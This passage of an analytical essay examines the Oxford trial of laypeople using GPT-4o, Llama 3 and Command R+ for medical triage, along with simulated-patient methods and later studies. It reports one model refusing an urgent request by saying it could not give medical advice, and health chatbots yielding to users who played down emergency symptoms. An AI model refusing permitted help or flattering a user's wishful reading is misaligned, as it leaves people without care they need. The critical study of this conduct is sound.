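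In a survey after the task, GPT-4o's users were more willing than controls to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done worse than controls at naming conditions and no better at choosing what level of care to seek. Participants could not have known this because nobody told them the right answers, and nobody tells people who use a chatbot at home either.

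### Where the right answers were lost

Bean and colleagues checked whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in each conversation. GPT-4o identified a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it worked alone and mentioned one in 65.7% of conversations, but its users named one in under 34.5% of their final answers. About half of the drop therefore occurred between the conversation and the user's final answer.

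| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ had the lowest score when tested alone and the highest in conversation with users. But its users named the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers, an average of 0.34 to 0.43 per response, compared with 0.55 to 0.67 for controls. A developer who chose among these models by their scores when tested alone would have learned little about which one would mention the right condition to a real user.

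The researchers attribute the models' lower score in conversation than alone to information that users did not pass on. That is probably the main cause, but the models were also answering different questions in the two settings. In the model-alone test, the researchers told the model to name all the relevant conditions. A participant might have asked only whether to see a doctor, which a model can answer sensibly without naming any condition.

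Missing information is a less likely explanation for the loss after the conversation, because the relevant condition was already on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were on the reference list. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

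If participants had copied out every condition the model mentioned, between 66% and 73% of them would have scored a correct answer under the trial's scoring rule, compared with 47% of the control group. This would help a patient much less than the score suggests, because about two-thirds of the copied conditions would be wrong. But it means that the conversations often contained a correct answer and that participants did not know which parts to keep.

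The researchers also used GPT-4o to extract every medical condition from each reply, and the main article does not describe a check on its accuracy. A model that mentioned meningitis only to rule it out could have received credit for suggesting it. If that happened often, the figures for how often models suggested relevant conditions in conversations are somewhat too high, and more of the loss was due to the models and less to users ignoring their suggestions.

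### What people and models wrote

To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked.

One of the incomplete messages came from a participant given the gallstones vignette. The participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, sometimes caused vomiting and seemed to coincide with takeaways. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the final answer. The researchers say the message left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain, although the participant did describe it as severe. The location would have been useful, and the model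 could have asked for it.

The models made mistakes that had little to do with what users left out. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term, "pre-eclampsia" or "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. One model recommended that a participant in the British study call an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Users sometimes recovered from such errors. In a conversation about the renal colic vignette, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

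People also used the models in very different ways. Several asked mostly closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited the model's likely answers. Two seem to have trusted the model as they would a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant held back a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions.

The best-known example in the study is a pair of conversations with GPT-4o about the sudden headache, both printed in The Star. One participant described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and painkillers. The other participant described "the worst headache ever", which had come on suddenly, with a stiff neck, poor concentration and an inability to stand light, and asked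 what to do. GPT-4o recommended immediate medical attention for possible meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

Bean said that "very, very small words make very big differences". *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) lists large changes after slight variations in wording as one of three main problems. But only the second participant mentioned the sudden onset, one of the most important signs of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, so the second message would also have alarmed a doctor more. A stronger criticism of GPT-4o is that its reply to the first message was dangerous anyway, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis and should not be treated by lying down.

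The pair is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o gave bad advice and weaker evidence that it was inconsistent. To test for inconsistency, the researchers could add the word "suddenly" to the first message, send each version many times and compare the replies. With only one reply to each message, they cannot separate the effect of the wording from random variation in the model's answers.

Thirty conversations are also too few for precise figures. If 16 out of 30 began with incomplete information, the true share among all 1,800 could plausibly be anywhere between about 36% and 70%. The Star reports that about half the time "mistakes appeared to be the result of user error". This overstates the finding further, because a participant who began with incomplete information could still reach the right answer.

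It is also debatable whether a partial first message is an error. Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors, and doctors ask questions to fill the gaps. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user-experience specialist at the University of North Carolina, told VentureBeat that patients do this because they do not know what is relevant, and that at worst they lie out of embarrassment. Bean told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, that users should not necessarily bear the burden of writing the perfect question.

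*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Two experts rated the models in 12 long conversations from the trial, using an instrument that medical schools use to assess applicants' manner with patients. The models were nearly always polite. They did worst on structuring, which includes asking targeted questions at the right time. The raters rarely saw them do this. In one conversation, a participant opened by asking for urgent medical help, and the model replied that it could not give medical advice. The participant had to send several more messages to get a list of possible conditions.

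Some of the failures that Amelung and colleagues quote look more like software faults than poor communication. One participant asked how urgent their symptoms were and was told that the model "couldn't find any relevant information". Another received an empty reply mid-conversation, even though the researchers had replaced participants whose model failed to respond. The 12 conversations were among the longest for their vignettes, and people may well have kept typing because things were going badly, so such faults could be much rarer in the other conversations. If they were common, part of the gap between models alone and models with users would be due to how the researchers had connected the models.

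### Does the scoring favour the models?

An answer on conditions was correct if anything in it matched the reference list, and wrong entries cost nothing. This favours longer lists. Suppose that every condition on a list has a 38.7% chance of being right, the rate for participants' answers, and that the entries are independent of each other. The chance that a list of k conditions contains at least one match is then

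1 − (1 − 0.387)ᵏ,

which is 39% for one condition, 77% for three and 91% for five. A model could therefore score above 90% with guesses no better than the participants' own, as long as it made five of them. Real lists are not independent guesses, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the length of the list could account for much of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%.

Bean and colleagues reply that participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so the rule was close to asking for a single correct answer. This is a fair defence of the participants' scores, but it does not cover the models' scores, because the main article does not report how many conditions the models named when they worked alone. A fairer comparison would count only the first condition on each list, or give participants and models the same number of guesses.

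The disposition scores avoid this problem, since both models and people had to choose one of five options. The gap is much smaller on this measure: the models alone scored 56.3%, and the best group of users scored a little under 44.2%. For Llama 3, the difference between the model and its users was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). GPT-4o and Command R+ still did better alone than their users did under this stricter scoring, but by far less than 60 points.

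List length could also affect the comparison with the controls. The average of 1.33 seems to cover only the people who used models. If controls copied several possible causes from an NHS page, they had more chances of a match, which would explain part of their advantage. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can check this by counting the entries. The controls named relevant conditions more often but did not choose better dispositions. For someone deciding whether to go to hospital, naming a relevant condition may matter less than the attention given to that result implies.

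The matching seems to have worked well. Software accepted an answer if its spelling differed from a reference condition by at most 20% of the characters. On 200 answers that the researchers also marked by hand, the software wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two. They used the same 200 answers to choose the 20% limit, so the error rate on the rest may be slightly higher, but it would have to be far higher to cast doubt on the main results.

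### Repeated responses and a small set of cases

Most participants gave two responses, and someone who is good at one vignette is likely to be good at another. The tests in the main article compare 600 responses with 600 others, and it does not describe any adjustment for this. The margin of error points the same way. For the overall disposition score of 43.0%, the researchers give a margin of 2.0 points, which is what the usual formula produces for 2,400 unrelated responses. (For the conditions mentioned in conversation, they give margins of about 6 points where the same formula gives less than 4, and the article does not explain why.)

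How much could this matter? The smallest gap on conditions is between 47.0% for controls and 34.5% for the best model arm, or 12.5 points. If all the responses were unrelated,

standard error = √(0.47 × 0.53 / 600 + 0.345 × 0.655 / 600) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 points. In the worst case, everyone would get both vignettes right or both wrong, and a second response would add no information. Each arm would then be worth only 300 responses, and the standard error would rise to 4.0 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 20 points, which still excludes zero. The controls' advantage therefore survives even the most pessimistic assumption. Allowing for repeated responses would make the results on disposition less precise, but those already showed no difference.

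The use of only ten vignettes is a more serious limitation. More participants make the results more precise for those cases but don't show what would happen with others. Success varied greatly between vignettes, and for some combinations of model and vignette fewer than 20% of participants got the answer right. With ten different cases, the gap between model users and controls might have been larger or absent.

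The trial partly follows the checklist's advice on sampling. The researchers say they wanted common conditions that varied in urgency and had symptoms people could describe in ordinary words. They acknowledge that results might differ for rare diseases or unusual symptoms. The models could have an advantage with a rare disease, because a search engine is less useful to people who don't know what to search for.

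### Pretending to be ill

The participants' symptoms were made up. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI in medicine at Stanford University, pointed out in The Star that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they are asking about their own health.

It is hard to say which way using vignettes instead of real patients biases the results. Real patients have no written summary to consult, and they are probably worse at describing their symptoms when they are frightened or in severe pain, so in those respects the trial was easier than real life. Two other differences would make it harder. Real patients know more than a vignette can contain, so if a model asks whether the pain spreads to the shoulder, they can answer, while a participant may find nothing about it in the text. Patients with a bad headache also have a much stronger reason to keep asking than someone earning £2.25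 for two vignettes.

Some of these problems also affected the control group, whose members read the same vignettes for the same pay. The comparison between the groups is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. It could still be biased, because a chatbot depends on users to describe symptoms in a way that a web page does not, so anything that made participants describe them badly would have hurt the model users' results more.

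Bean and colleagues used vignettes to limit the risk to participants and to give every arm comparable cases. They accept that vignettes leave out the urgency and stress of a real illness, and recommend moving to more realistic tests once models succeed with written ones. This order is sensible because it would be hard to justify letting a model advise people with real chest pain when a similar test with invented patients had shown no benefit.

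## Whether exam questions or simulated patients can replace human participants

Data collection for the medical trial took nearly eight weeks, and the 1,298 participants earned about £2,900 in total. That is cheap for a randomised trial, but the figure excludes the doctors' and researchers' work, and a developer would have to repeat the trial for every new model. A test without people can finish in hours. Bean and colleagues checked whether two common substitutes, exam questions and simulated patients, would have predicted how their participants did.

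### Exam questions about the same conditions

The exam questions came from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 that mentioned conditions on the doctors' reference lists, from 6 for the tinnitus vignette to 40 each for pneumonia and anaemia. For each vignette, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the accuracy of the people who had used that model. This gave 60 comparisons across three models, ten vignettes and two outcomes (conditions and disposition).

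The models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores in 56 of the comparisons, including all 30 for conditions. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly, so a pass did not guarantee that users would do well.

The count of 56 does not rule out predictive validity, though. If users always scored 40 points below the exam, a developer could predict their scores by subtracting 40. It matters more whether users did better on the vignettes where exam scores were higher. Bean and colleagues write that the two scores were "largely uncorrelated", but the main article gives no coefficient, and some sets of questions were too small for a reliable score. There were only six tinnitus questions, so one answer changes that score by 17 points. The trial also could not test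 whether an exam identifies the best model for users, because the three groups of users had such similar results, especially on disposition.

*ChatBench* (2025), by Chang, Anderson and Hofman, provides firmer evidence because people and models answered the same questions. Participants answered 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, with help from GPT-4o or a small Llama model. Across questions, the correlation between the model-alone score and users' accuracy was only about 0.45. It would have been at least 0.88 if users had received and submitted the model's usual answers. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models answered alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them.

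Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but that a user got wrong. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, often because the user had asked a related question or left out something essential. Exam scores can't reflect these failures because an exam always supplies the full question.

### A language model as the patient

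A simulated user is a language model prompted to play the person who consults another model. In the Oxford experiment, GPT-4o received a vignette and a prompt to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It then talked to one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of model and vignette, 300 in all.

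| | Models alone | Simulated patients | People using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

Simulated patients did better than people on both measures. On disposition they scored almost the same as the models alone, which suggests that GPT-4o, playing the patient, may have chosen the disposition largely by itself. It had the whole vignette in its prompt, and telling it to have no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge. Running the simulated patients without an assistant would have tested this, but the main article reports no such run.

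The simulated patients' results also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. A developer might conclude from this that a model was perfectly safe for some conditions and useless for others, when some real people succeed and others fail with the same vignette.

*The Average Patient* (2026) offers an explanation for this uniformity. In the study, 17 models answered psychiatric questionnaires as patients with a stated severity of illness, and their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real respondents with the same total score. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, the models reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99% of responses with fairly high totals. Only about half of real people with those totals did, because symptoms such as poor sleep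 and trouble concentrating vary from person to person.

The researchers express the limit on variation as an "information budget":

H(answers) ≤ I(persona; answers) + Σ H(each answer | persona)

H measures how varied the answers are, in bits. The first term on the right is the variation from giving simulated patients different personas, or descriptions. The second is the randomness that remains once the persona is fixed. A persona that names one of four severities contributes at most 2 bits. In the Oxford experiment, every simulated patient with a given vignette had the same prompt, so the first term was zero, and conversations could end differently only because of chance differences in the two models' wording. In simulated psychiatric interviews, supplying real people's symptom profiles restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation.

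### What the regression slopes show

Bean and colleagues also tested whether simulated patients and people scored worse on the same vignettes. For each model, they fitted a line predicting people's accuracy on the ten vignettes from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored 20 points higher on one vignette than on another, people would also score 20 points higher on average. A slope of 0 would mean that simulated patients' scores did not help predict which vignettes people found hard.

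| Model | Slope for disposition (95% interval) | Slope for conditions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (0.08 to 0.58) | −0.01 (−0.35 to 0.33) |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 (0.00 to 0.62) | −0.17 (−0.46 to 0.12) |
| Command R+ | 0.20 (−0.18 to 0.58) | −0.01 (−0.52 to 0.50) |

All six intervals exclude 1, so this simulation could not have replaced the participants. But the intervals are wide because there were only ten vignettes per model, and several are compatible with anything from no relationship to a moderate one.

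The all-or-nothing scores also partly explain the low slopes for disposition. Suppose simulated patients scored 0% on five vignettes and 100% on the other five, while people scored 27% and 60% on the same two groups. The simulation would have separated the hard cases from the easy ones perfectly, but the slope would still be only 0.33. So the simulation may have been somewhat useful for finding cases where people choose the wrong level of care. There is no comparable sign that it was useful for conditions.

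Bean and colleagues conclude that safety testing must move away from benchmarks and simulations to real users. Their experiment does not show that every simulation must fail, because it used one patient model and one prompt, which did not tell the simulated patient to forget, withhold or misunderstand anything. The simulation's failure does count against common practice at the time, because they adapted the prompt from what they considered the state of the art.

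### Patients who withhold, exaggerate or forget

Several groups have since built less cooperative simulated patients. In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) took 85 cases written for clinical exams and varied five kinds of patient behaviour, each at two levels of severity. In one case, a patient with vertigo withholds 9 of 15 relevant facts until the doctor asks directly, explains why the fact matters and offers reassurance. Fabricating patients distort their symptoms or invent new ones. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, played the doctor in 7,225 conversations.

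Diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.9 points on average when patients withheld information and by 22.4 when they fabricated it. Vague or incoherent speech made no significant difference, because the patients still supplied the facts. Models that asked more questions recovered more of the withheld information, but asking more did not protect them against false information. Combining behaviours could be worse than either alone. When a vertigo patient both withheld and fabricated information, four of the five models wrongly diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain), although all five had been right when the patient did only one of the two.

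These results help compare the harm done by different behaviours, but they don't measure how often real patients behave in these ways. Luo and colleagues checked that the simulated patient followed its script but did not compare it with people. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine scripted behaviours when playing the patient, while GPT-5.1 carried out only two. The score depends on the doctor model's diagnosis, so the benchmark cannot detect the other failure in the Oxford trial, where the right condition was on the screen but the participant did not choose it.

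*VeriSim* (2026) reports a similar loss of 15 to 25 points when simulated patients communicate less clearly, with larger losses for smaller models. Experts rated its conversations as realistic, and such ratings are the usual way to validate a simulated patient. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which includes patients who give vague or incomplete answers, two senior physicians audited 32 conversations. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) used three physicians pretending to be patients as its human standard.

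Doctors know how patients talk to doctors, which may differ from what people type to a chatbot at home. They also disagree about what is realistic. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians preferred a vaguer simulated patient in 46.3% of comparisons and an older simulation in 24.4%, but their overall agreement was barely above chance (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.48 when the researchers counted only definite judgements within each physician's area of confidence. Even perfect agreement would show only that the messages sounded right, and a simulated patient that sounds right can still make better decisions than a person would.

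### Simulations that researchers compared with people

The more demanding checks come from outside medicine. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 requests to an automated customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and stay polite when things went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In a small follow-up, a prompt based on these findings made some behaviours more human but lowered the simulator's overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

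*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same tasks with participants in four countries. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Simulated results differed from human ones by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulation that looks acceptable on average can therefore be a poor guide to results for one group.

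Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks. People succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where simulated users had failed in all five runs. Some of that gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, since simulated users with a true success rate of 30% on a task would still fail all five runs about 17% of the time.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which people used assistants for mathematics tutoring or writing. Ratings of the assistants based on simulated conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Giving each simulator a profile of a real user's knowledge and style raised these correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. But Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the same conversations they were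 trying to reproduce, so the method needs human data first. Any savings come later, when a developer reuses the profiles to test new assistants.

*ChatBench* measured whether the user ended up with the right answer, which is closer to the outcome measured in the medical trial. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on real conversations about 237 questions and tested it on 159 others.

| Correlation with users' accuracy on the held-out questions | GPT-4o as assistant | Llama as assistant |
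|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator was a worse guide to human results than giving the model the question directly, because it did not reproduce people's mistakes. Training helped considerably, but for Llama the simulator was still barely a better guide than the model-alone score.

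*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit when simulators are used to train assistants. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is about chance, while one trained with a simulator fitted to real conversations won 58%. However, fitting to real conversations doesn't always make a simulator more realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, a simulator built by much the same method. It scored 62 for similarity to people, against 76 for the best general-purpose model, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

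None of these checks involved patients. Of the medical simulations, only the Oxford one was compared with the decisions of ordinary people, and it failed that comparison.

### When to rely on a simulation

Simulated users can reveal faults serious enough to reject a system, even when they are far from realistic enough to justify approving one. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya, using simulated users that local experts had compared with real conversations. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies, but withdrew their advice when the user played down the symptoms without giving new facts. When a simulated user who was 32 weeks pregnant said the baby was moving less and put it down to sleep, one chatbot agreed that this "can be normal".

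If a real user could plausibly have sent the messages that led to a failure like this, the chatbot needs fixing, even if the simulation is unrealistic in other ways. But the developer cannot infer from the simulation how often the failure will happen, and passing shows only that the chatbot can handle those simulated users.

Researchers need to compare a simulation directly with human participants before using it in their place. The following steps draw on the recommendations of Zhou and colleagues and on the faults in the studies above.

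1. Record conversations and final decisions from the kind of people who will use the system. Use some of them to improve the simulator, and keep different people and different cases for the check.
2. Give the simulator the held-out cases, with the same assistant, questions and scoring that people had. Ten cases are too few. If the correlation between simulated and human accuracy is 0.6, its 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89 with ten cases and from 0.46 to 0.71 with a hundred.
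3. Compare the average scores, the variation between users with the same case, and which cases are hard. Do this separately for each important group of users, and decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable.
4. Check that the simulation predicts people's results better than the model-alone score does. Otherwise there is no reason to use it.
5. If the purpose is to choose between assistants, include several that give people clearly different results, and see whether the simulation ranks them in the same order.

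A developer whose simulator passes can use it to compare systems on many cases, then have people complete a smaller set that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. If the ranking or main conclusion differs with people, the human result should take precedence. The developer needs to repeat the comparison for a new group of users or a new kind of task, and probably after a large change to the assistant.

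A claim that a model helps people requires a control group, because uplift is how much better people do with a model than without it. A simulated patient that already has GPT-4o's medical knowledge cannot show how much someone without that knowledge would gain from using a model.

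## Whether the medical result holds for newer models and in other trials

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and OpenAI has since phased out GPT-4o, its model in the trial. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times, in the report that The Star reprinted, that current ChatGPT models answer health questions significantly better and make fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports much the same defence. If it is right, the trial's GPT-4o results do not reflect how current ChatGPT models perform.

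Several changes since 2024 affect the points where right answers were lost in the trial. Participants left out symptoms, and OpenAI says its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The models often chose the wrong disposition even when they worked alone, and none of them was a reasoning model. Participants also did not use a consumer product. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that the researchers reached the models through a programming interface, without the background instructions that can shape how a chatbot deals with users. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the service is built for conversations over several turns, in which patients answer questions and add context.

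### What better models would have to change

Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound, and they expect newer models, reasoning models and models specialised for medicine to do better on medical benchmarks. They say it is unclear whether real users would benefit, or whether the gap between the model alone and the people using it would grow. Their data give some support to this doubt. On dispositions, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than Llama 3 when each was tested alone, but neither model's users differed significantly from the control group.

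In the trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but users named one in only about a third of their answers, so users kept roughly half of the correct suggestions. Suppose a newer model asks such good questions that it mentions a relevant condition 95% of the time. If users still keep only half of its correct suggestions, about 48% of users will name a relevant condition, almost the same as in the control group, which had no model. To do better than the control group, the newer model would also have to make its conclusion clearer to the user.

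Running the trial again would settle this. Members of the public would use either a current chatbot or their normal sources, and the researchers would score their final decisions. A third group could use Llama 3, whose weights anyone can still download, so that the new results could be compared with the old ones. The objection is correct if users of the current chatbot beat both other groups, and the Oxford reply is correct if the current model does much better alone but its users do not. With 600 responses per group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point rise in correct dispositions. Nobody appears to have published such a trial with models from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence comes from studies that differ from the Oxford trial.

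### Two other trials with the public

In the closest published trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin asked laypeople what kind of care a case needed, both before and after they used a tool. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a symptom checker, an app made for this purpose. With a language model, it went from 54.8% to 54.2%, a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.79).

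The language-model result repeats the Oxford finding on dispositions with a different team and design. The symptom-checker result rules out the idea that people simply ignore a machine's advice about their health. Symptom checkers typically ask a set series of questions and give one recommendation, so users don't have to guess which symptoms matter or choose between several suggestions. That may be why the app helped, but Kopka and colleagues deliberately chose a high-performing app, which may simply have given better advice than the language model. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed users, who tended to rely on the technology to gather and analyse information but combined it and made the final decision themselves.

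This trial confirms that a language model can leave people's decisions unchanged. It also shows that software can improve them, which makes it more plausible that a chatbot that asks the right questions and gives a clear conclusion would do so too.

A much larger trial has finished in China. The registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to a search engine or to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, ranked up to three possible causes by likelihood and chose one of four levels of care, then used the tool and answered again. The researchers also gave the vignettes to 33 experienced physicians and to four models working alone.

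The design avoids several weaknesses of the Oxford trial. It has almost five times as many vignettes, each participant sees only one, and everyone gets the same number of guesses, so participants cannot raise their scores by listing more conditions. Some participants used DeepSeek r1, a reasoning model, which partly addresses the criticism that the Oxford trial tested no reasoning models.

The researchers excluded search-engine users who finished in under three minutes and DeepSeek users who finished in under six. The longer cutoff is reasonable if chatting takes longer than searching. Otherwise, it removes more of the hurried participants from the DeepSeek group and makes the model look better than it is. The researchers also excluded people who answered "don't know", which is a real outcome of a search for medical advice.

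The trial ran from April to July 2025, according to a copy of the registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology. No results seem to have appeared since, and their absence is not evidence for either side.

### Studies that score something other than the decision

Several newer studies test newer models with people, but they measure the quality of the conversation. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested a chatbot that asks for context before it answers. In a comparison with 130 people, participants preferred it to the model it was built from, and found it more helpful and its questions more relevant. In interviews, people said they valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. This removes the worry that users would find a chatbot tiresome if it asked more questions. The study did not test whether participants made better decisions.

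Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, randomised 5,960 American adults in Google's health app into two groups. All had the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one group it came with only brief instructions. In the other it followed a set procedure, in which it gathered context, explained what to expect at the appointment, answered questions, and helped the patient decide what to ask the doctor. Of these adults, 802 had a relevant conversation, and the researchers received survey answers about 460 of the 866 conversations.

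| | Brief instructions | Set procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Clinicians rated the preparation comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |

The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the instructions alone. That supports The Decoder's point that tests of bare models may understate what a finished product can do. But every participant used AI, so the trial cannot show whether a chatbot prepares people better than a search engine or a list on paper. Feeling prepared is also a weak measure of being prepared. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' ratings and those of the clinicians who reviewed the conversations.

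Google has also tested its medical chatbot AMIE in a clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that AMIE interviewed patients before urgent primary-care appointments at a Boston hospital, and that 98 of the 114 who enrolled completed both the chat and the visit. Doctors watched every chat live and never had to stop one on the safety grounds agreed in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six and noted one invented statement. The research paper, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), adds that doctors thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of cases.

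Unlike the Oxford and Berlin studies, this one involved real patients with real complaints. But it had no comparison group, so we can't tell how the same visits would have gone without AMIE. None of the 98 chats was stopped for safety reasons, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. The patients also already had appointments, so AMIE did not have to persuade anyone to seek care, while people in the Oxford trial had to decide whether to seek it at all.

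The skills that AMIE's successors still lack may matter most for that decision. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), researchers rated 120 telehealth consultations, some conducted by primary-care doctors and others by AI systems. The better AI system came fairly close to the doctors on diagnosis (73% against 84%) and on the treatment plan (82% against 90%). It fell furthest behind on empathy, taking a thorough history, and checking that patients had understood. Poor history-taking loses information that the patient could have given the model, and poor checking loses some of what the model tells the patient. Bean and colleagues recorded both losses with far older models.

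### Do newer models give better advice on their own?

Tests of models' answers can show whether newer models give better advice, which is the objection's premise, but not whether people use that advice well. The results are more mixed than either OpenAI or the Oxford researchers assumed.

In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) gave ten OpenAI models 45 real cases that patients had posted on an "ask the doctor" website. Two doctors had agreed that two of the cases were emergencies, 30 needed a doctor less urgently and 13 needed only self-care. The models answered each case ten times, and some of the results with an ordinary prompt were as follows.

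| Model | All cases | Non-urgent doctor's visit | Self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 90.3% | 2.3% |
| o3 | 70.7% | 93.7% | 13.1% |
| o4 mini | 69.3% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 70.7% | 92.0% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 80.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |

A program that told everyone to see a doctor within the week would score 66.7% on these cases, more than GPT-4o and far more than GPT-5.2. Reasoning models from 2025 scored somewhat higher than this program. But the later GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4o, which the Oxford trial used, so a newer model is not automatically a better adviser, and the trial's results may not even be a "lower bound" for newer models.

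GPT-5.2 erred mostly on the side of caution. It almost never recommended self-care, so when it got a non-urgent case wrong, it was probably sending the patient to an emergency department. Oxford participants tended to underestimate how urgent their case was, so a chatbot that slightly overstates urgency might push some users towards the right answer in serious cases. It would also send more people with minor complaints to a doctor. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign of that in 2024, but they warned that developers have an incentive to make models risk-averse, and their finding may no longer hold. Kopka and Feufel's test included only two emergencies, so it provides almost no evidence about the more dangerous mistake of underestimating urgency.

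*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers that mistake better. It examined 50 high-risk answers about respiratory problems from each chatbot. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These are the newest models in any of these tests, and the choice of chatbot still seems to matter a good deal.

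*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations in four countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. The "high-risk rate" rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four. But users were not randomly assigned to models, so the rate could have risen even as the advice improved if people trusted later models with more serious problems. This makes the study a poor basis for ranking models, though it is still a good reason to examine real conversations.

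### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

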